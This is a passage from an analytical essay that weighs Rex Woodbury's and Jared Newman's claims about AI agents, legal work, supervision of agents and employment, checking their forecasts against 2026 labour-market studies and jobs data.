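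The resulting division of work looks much like Woodbury's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Woodbury saw early on that coding was heading this way. In Digital Native's *AI in 2023*, as quoted on the site Glasp, he wrote that the assistant Copilot generated about 40% of the code in projects using it and was "headed to 80% within five years". The later figures measure decisions rather than code, so they don't strictly test his forecast.

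The three reasons for keeping a person involved will probably weaken at different speeds. Satisfaction may weaken first, since people get used to new tools. Error-catching will last as long as people find mistakes that automated checks miss. Responsibility could outlast both, because a law or a client can require a human signature no matter how reliable the AI becomes. Even then, a firm may need far fewer people to sign off on work than it once needed to do it.

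### Sarah's day at Rex's Chex

In *The Year of Invisible AI*, Woodbury applies the same design to law. He invents a food company, Rex's Chex, with a legal team of a dozen, and follows a lawyer called Sarah through a day before and after the company adopts Sandstone, legal software from a start-up Daybreak had backed.

| Task | Before Sandstone | With Sandstone |
|---|---|---|
| A distribution agreement for Costco | Sarah spends 20 minutes looking for the last agreement and finds three versions. The new one is unfinished when she leaves. | The software finds the latest signed agreement and drafts changes. Sarah adjusts one clause and sends it back within half an hour. |
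| Whether packaging can say "heart-healthy" | She asks which product it is for and waits two hours. The question is still open that evening. | The software finds official guidance and wording the company approved before, then drafts an answer. She edits one line and replies in 15 minutes. |
| A 58-page manufacturing agreement | She cannot find a similar deal she half remembers, so she starts reading from page one. | The software flags four departures from standard terms and shows how the company handled similar ones. She reviews the changes and approves them. |
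| A report on open contracts | She updates a spreadsheet for 40 minutes and doubts that it is accurate. | She exports the figures from a dashboard in two clicks. |

In Woodbury's example, AI lets Sarah go home at 5:30 with an empty inbox instead of at 5:45 with work outstanding. He calls the example oversimplified, and everything in it goes right. Much of the time she saves comes from searching and record-keeping, where a gain is plausible. But some of her trouble comes from bad filing, which the company could reduce without AI by marking which Costco agreement is final.

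The manufacturing agreement is a harder case. In the first version of the day Sarah starts to read all of it, and in the second she works from four passages the software has flagged. If it has missed a fifth, she will find it only by reading the rest, which would use up much of the time saved. The packaging answer carries a similar risk, because official guidance attached to a draft makes the draft look reliable even if the guidance doesn't apply.

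Sarah's approvals could also help automate her own job. Woodbury quotes Jaya Gupta, who argues that such systems should begin with a person approving the agent's proposals and automate more as similar cases repeat, using past decisions as precedent. The quality of that precedent depends on how well Sarah checks the proposals. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of accept and reject decisions does not show whether the reviewer checked carefully or rubber-stamped. Gupta wants the system to store the reasons too, which would help, though busy lawyers may not write them down.

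Measurements of real legal work would be better evidence than an imagined day. Anthropic found that legal occupations were among the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software, so some lawyers are clearly finding uses for agents. But the data cover a coding tool rather than a product like Sandstone, and they don't measure the hours lawyers saved or the quality of their contracts, so they cannot confirm Sarah's half-hour turnaround or Woodbury's expectation that cheaper legal work will enlarge legal teams.

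### Workers as managers of agents

*The Third Workforce* goes further than the egg theory, because the agent does the job and the person supervises. Woodbury divides the history of work into three phases. Before the 2000s, employees worked in physical offices, and their employers used payroll and accounting services built for them. From the 2000s to the early 2020s, work moved online, people began to earn a living on platforms such as YouTube and Fiverr, and new companies helped firms hire across borders. In the third phase, which is now beginning, some workers are software, or "non-human economic participants".

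A programmer in this phase might supervise five coding agents instead of writing code herself. Woodbury asks how suppliers should price those agents. Business software usually costs a fixed amount per user, which makes little sense if the software replaces users. Suppliers could instead base the price on how much an agent produces compared with a full-time worker. If the programmer earns $150,000 a year and each agent produces as much as she used to, five agents priced at full parity would cost $750,000 a year. Woodbury doubts that employers will pay that much, and competition between suppliers should push the price down. The programmer's own pay depends instead on how many other people could supervise the agents as well as she does.

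Supervision also takes time. At the speeds in Dissanayake's experiment, a person who found the hidden mistakes would finish five or six small tasks an hour, while one who missed them would finish about ten. An employer who counts only finished tasks will prefer the faster worker. Running five agents at once increases the pressure to hurry, so the gain from adding agents depends on how much of their work needs checking.

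Woodbury raises several questions about this workforce without trying to settle them:

- **Tax.** He asks how to tax an AI sales representative that books $2 million in a quarter. The company that employs it already owes tax on its profits. The more serious loss to the government would be the income and payroll taxes that a human representative would have paid.
- **Blame.** He expects agents to cause enormous disasters and their developers and customers to blame each other. A supervisor who clicked "approve" would be a convenient third party to blame.
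- **Labour rights.** He asks whether agents can be exploited and who owns what they produce, while conceding that the idea sounds a bit silly. Ownership is a matter for contracts and property law, and firms will have to settle it whether or not agents have interests of their own.

In *Bicycles for the Mind*, a 2026 Digital Native essay, Woodbury compares Claude to "a hyper-productive employee" and says Daybreak could barely function without it. He also introduces Sentience, a Daybreak company that builds a digital version of a person from their emails, calendar, messages and notes. He uses his to recall what people told him and to draft replies, and colleagues can ask it questions when he is busy. He acknowledges serious privacy concerns and says users can control who sees what.

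Woodbury suggests that a colleague who wants to know why an engineer changed a setting could ask the engineer's digital version. That saves the engineer an interruption, but it also makes it easier for her employer to do without her when she leaves. Woodbury says individuals own these models, but he doesn't discuss what happens if an employer demands access to one as a condition of the job.

### Advice for founders and advice for employees

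In *The Post-Agentic Founder*, Woodbury's partner Jared Newman discusses the skills needed to direct agents. Newman writes that for most of the past century, an ambitious person did best by mastering one important field, so someone who wanted to cure cancer became an oncologist. Now he would encourage that person to build systems that help discover treatments. As models improve, he expects that mathematical ability will lose value and that the scarce skill will be knowing where to apply the models and how to organise people around them.

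Newman looks for founders who can split a large problem into parts, assign them to agents and know when to step in, as a good player does in a strategy game. He also wants people who spend time with customers, learn things that no dataset contains, and recognise when a result is correct. The last two depend on knowing a field, so his argument gives expertise a larger role than its opening suggests.

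Anthropic's data on Claude Code support part of this. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep mastery added little. In sessions that produced code, managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because managing people is good practice for directing agents. Or they may just be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted, which counts toward success.

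That measure probably understates the value of mastery. Anthropic used Claude to judge both the user's expertise and the outcome from transcripts, and the evidence of success included passing tests. The code in Dissanayake's experiment also passed its tests despite hidden mistakes, and advanced programmers found more of those mistakes than intermediate ones did. An expert's advantage may be in catching errors in work that Anthropic's measure would count as successful.

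Some of Newman's advice is useful to employees. A lawyer or an accountant who can define a problem precisely, give an agent the right background and spot a wrong answer will get more from it. But a founder chooses the problem and the tools, and owns a share of the company that gains value if it succeeds. An employee usually gets the problem from a manager and the tools from the IT department, and has no automatic claim to the gain if five agents multiply her output. She may also need the mastery that Newman plays down, since a hospital will not let her practise oncology just because she is good at directing agents.

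Companies and their employees can have opposing interests. Newman admires a founder who spent more time building his own personnel system than his product. The attraction is that a company can record its employees' every meeting, message and email, and reward them accordingly. This helps the founder because the organisation becomes more capable as the models improve, but it also means the company can keep much of what an employee knows after she leaves.

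## Forecasts of hiring and layoffs, checked against labour-market data

Woodbury makes most of his employment forecasts in *5,127 Layers*. The title refers to Coruscant, a planet in Star Wars whose inhabitants kept building new levels of city over old ones. He thinks AI enthusiasts want to jump from the ground to the top level without building those in between, because they confuse "AI can now do X" with "AI will now do X". Woodbury writes that AI's capabilities double about every six months, but that adoption follows no such law.

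Woodbury expects hiring to slow without mass layoffs, output per worker to rise enormously, and demand for engineers to grow. He doesn't put a number on any of these forecasts.

### How fast AI is spreading

Woodbury supports his forecast of slow change with examples from older technologies. A quarter-century after Amazon went public, only 20% of shopping happens online. Companies keep 60% of their data in the cloud, half of households still have cable television, and mobile payments account for 15% to 20% of transactions.

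By some measures, AI is spreading much faster. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite research from 2024 and 2025 showing that close to 50% of US workers used AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a Census Bureau survey in which 25.0% of US workplaces used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

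Woodbury says only one in three Americans has used ChatGPT, but he gives no source. His figure and the worker surveys could both be right, since many Americans are children or retired and ChatGPT is only one product. Someone who uses only Claude counts as a non-user in his figure, so it understates how many people AI has reached.

His older examples also measure something different from the Census figure. The 20% for online shopping is a share of spending, and far more than 20% of people have bought something online. The Census figure counts every firm that uses AI at all, even if only to draft one advertisement. The figure comparable to online shopping's 20% would be the share of work that AI does, which could be small even where half the staff use it. AI was also easier to start using, because a chatbot runs in a browser, whereas shops needed new terminals before customers could pay by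 phone. Woodbury's examples are therefore a poor guide to how soon people try AI, but a better one to how long organisations take to rearrange work around it.

AI use is also uneven, which fits Woodbury's description of a gulf between early adopters and everyone else. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth in use has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees.

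### Shumer's and Amodei's forecasts

Woodbury wrote the essay partly in reply to Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compares the current moment to February 2020, just before Covid upended daily life. Shumer says he now describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. He expects people in law, finance, medicine and other fields to have the same experience soon, and says AI developers predict it will take one to five years.

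Shumer's main evidence is his own job, where he judges the results himself and calls them "usually perfect". But the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment were also confident in most of the code where they had missed mistakes.

Shumer and Woodbury disagree less about timing than Woodbury implies. Shumer thinks AI could be capable of massive disruption by the end of 2026, but that the effects will take time "to ripple through the economy". He expects delays from regulation, liability and institutional inertia, much the same reasons Woodbury gives. They disagree more about where displaced workers can go. Shumer argues that a factory worker could once retrain for an office job, but that AI is getting better at whatever an office worker might retrain for. Woodbury expects new jobs directing AI agents.

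Woodbury also rejects the forecast of mass layoffs that he says Dario Amodei keeps making. In a May 2025 interview with Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025), Amodei predicted 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years, so his forecast could still come true as late as May 2030. He spoke of eliminating jobs, especially entry-level ones, which a company can do without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Woodbury's own forecast of slower hiring therefore allows for much of what Amodei fears.

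Amodei has since changed his emphasis, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. But he still thinks large and lasting job losses are quite likely, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), IT之家's report on his June 2026 policy essay. IT之家 also notes that AI executives began to talk more about productivity as their companies prepared to go public.

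### The $13 trillion comparison

To show how much AI could change, Woodbury compares about $300 billion of US subscription software revenue with the $13 trillion US labour market, which is 43 times as large. He says everyone expects AI to take over the labour market. But the $13 trillion is what employers now pay people, and they will generally buy an AI agent only if it costs less than the person.

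Employers now pay $1.3 trillion a year for 10% of that labour. If agents did it at a fifth of the cost, the companies selling them would earn $260 billion, a little less than today's subscription software revenue. To earn $1.3 trillion at that price, the companies would need agents to do half of all paid work in the country. They would also keep less of each dollar, since Woodbury expects gross margins in software to fall from 90% to 70% as suppliers pay for the computing AI requires.

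AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of how much work their products replace. Revenue of $260 billion might disappoint an investor who had hoped for a share of $13 trillion, but workers would still have lost $1.3 trillion in wages, unless they found other jobs. An AI industry smaller than today's subscription software industry could therefore displace a tenth of paid labour.

### The Jevons paradox

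Woodbury bases his forecast for engineers on the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, after better steam engines had led people to burn more coal. According to *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, a blog post on the paradox, steam engines turned 0.5% of their fuel's energy into work around 1750 and 2% by 1800. The same work therefore took a quarter as much coal, so coal use could rise only if engines did more than four times as much work.

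Woodbury describes the paradox more loosely, as demand for a good rising when it becomes more accessible. That is true of nearly everything people buy, and it is too weak to support his conclusion. People will want more software if it gets cheaper, but the number of engineers will grow only if the extra demand outweighs the labour saved on each program.

Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy. Suppose AI halves both the price of a product and the labour needed to make each unit. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, output is multiplied by 2^*e* and total labour by half of that, or 2^(*e* − 1).

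| Elasticity of demand | Output | Total labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

Purchases rise in every row, as Woodbury says they will, but employment grows only in the last row. The example also assumes that suppliers pass on the whole saving. If they cut the price by only a quarter, total labour would fall by 23% even with an elasticity of 1.5.

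Woodbury says engineers will soon do in days work that used to take months. If three months' work, or about 60 working days, shrinks to three days, each engineer will produce 20 times as much. Employers will then need more engineers only if they want more than 20 times as much software. According to *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, programming has fitted the Jevons paradox so far, because each generation of tools made software cheaper and demand for programmers kept rising. But this cannot continue forever, because people cannot keep spending a growing share of their income on one thing.

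The post also quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who asks whether workers are more like coal or horses. Cheaper steam power increased demand for coal because steam engines ran on it, but the machines that replaced horses did not need them. American farms had about 26.5 million horses and other equines in 1915, and only 700,000 a century later. Woodbury expects AI to augment workers first and automate their work later, so by his own account the paradox may hold only for a while. More software means more work for engineers only until agents can do that work alone.

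Woodbury applies the same argument to in-house lawyers, and others make similar predictions. Chang (2026) argues in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* that AI will expand legal work. Angelo (2026) reports in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects more of both. The first of Chang's four mechanisms is the lower cost of legal services, which should bring in more work, but not necessarily enough to offset the time saved.

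Woodbury notes that the number of in-house lawyers in the US roughly doubled in 15 years. That is growth of nearly 5% a year, and most of it came before generative AI. He attributes the growth of in-house legal work to more complex regulation, heavier compliance demands and companies moving work in-house to save money. Moving work in-house takes it away from law firms, so the profession as a whole may not grow.

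Demand inside a company may also be inelastic. Rex's Chex, Woodbury's invented food company, won't sign more agreements with Costco just because Sarah can review them faster. It might ask her to check small contracts that it now signs unread, and Woodbury's forecast depends on how much of this extra work there is.

### Layoffs and hiring in 2026

The US jobs report for November 2026 shows slower hiring without mass unemployment, broadly as Woodbury predicted. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that unemployment was 4.0%. The average gain over the previous year was 67,000 jobs a month, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026).

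Little in the report points to AI as the cause. Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, and it had shrunk by a million over the year. Economist Carl Weinberg, whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers are adding few jobs because most people who want to work already have one. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) instead cites high interest rates and inflation. Leisure and hospitality, where chatbots are not an obvious cause of job losses, lost 31,000 jobs, far more than any other industry Rainey lists.

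Goldman Sachs counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Lichtenberg gives its total as 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies leave unfilled, where Woodbury expects to see AI's effect. It may also include layoffs that companies made for other reasons but blamed on AI.

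The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all the cuts they announced that month. The figure fell to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the counts probably depend more on a few large announcements, and on what companies choose to say, than on what the technology can do.

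Goldman's own model is more useful because it is not limited to announced layoffs. Its June estimate was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. That noticeably slows job growth when the whole economy gains 67,000 a month, but it is far from mass layoffs. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

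A recession would be a harder test of Woodbury's forecast. Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, today's low unemployment is weak evidence of what will happen in the next recession.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers who have lost jobs to AI are taking about five weeks longer to find a new one, and that those aged 35 and over are suffering most.

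The figures on technology jobs so far give little support to Woodbury's forecast for engineers. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in some of these jobs, as well as in marketing, graphic design and customer service. Unemployment among young tech workers has risen and is now above the rate for tech workers overall. But many tech workers don't write software, and demand for experienced engineers could be growing while beginners struggle to find work.

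### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined age directly, using ADP payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then measured employment since ChatGPT's launch.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no general loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its 2022 level rather than 110%). This shortfall was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

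The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Woodbury forecast this pattern of slower hiring without mass layoffs, but he did not say that it would mainly affect young people.

His expectation that augmentation will come before automation fits the data less well, because the two seem to be happening at the same time, to different people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished them using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Employment fell among young workers in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their work.

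Base pay has hardly changed. Autor and Thompson expected AI to lower entry-level pay and perhaps increase the number of entry-level jobs, but so far neither has happened in exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their regressions compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using firms present since 2018. Employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group. Interest rates do not explain this, since adjusting for them leaves a gap of 17.8 points. They also answered the interest-rate objection in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). But adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together leaves 8.0 points, which is not statistically significant.

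The education result is hard to interpret. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation.

Other findings are reasons for caution. Jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that estimates that account for overall changes in each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

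Studies that find little effect mostly look at the workforce as a whole. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, concluded in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several other studies that found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. Those findings are compatible with their own result, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, so even a large loss among them barely changes the total. They also cite a California study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates. If that result holds elsewhere, it will count against Woodbury's forecast.

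### Owners and wage earners

Payroll records count workers, not their output, so they cannot test Woodbury's forecast of enormous gains in output per worker. Lichtenberg thinks that, for now, AI looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. Companies worldwide are on course to invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP.

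Woodbury worries that capital markets will boom while people who live on wages struggle, and wage earners are currently losing ground. Rainey reports that hourly pay rose by 3% over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that even where AI isn't replacing individual jobs, the money for them is going to AI.

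None of this proves that AI is moving income from workers to owners. Inflation can erode wages on its own. Investment is also not profit, since some of the money pays construction workers and the investors may never get it back. Owners can also lose directly from AI. According to Shumer, software companies lost $1 trillion in market value in one week in February 2026.

Who gains in the long run depends partly on competition. In the earlier example, employers saved $1.04 trillion by replacing $1.3 trillion of labour with $260 billion of agents. If competition forces them to cut prices, much of that saving goes to customers, most of whom are also workers. Otherwise, shareholders keep it, and displaced workers who own no shares get none of it.

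Amodei's June essay addresses this problem more directly than Woodbury's call for retraining. IT之家 reports that Amodei supports training subsidies too, and wage insurance for people AI pushes into lower-paid work. If demand for human labour falls permanently, he would consider a basic income, funded by taxing the companies concerned or raising capital gains taxes. He also proposes giving everyone a capital account, so that people who now live only on wages would own part of the wealth AI creates.
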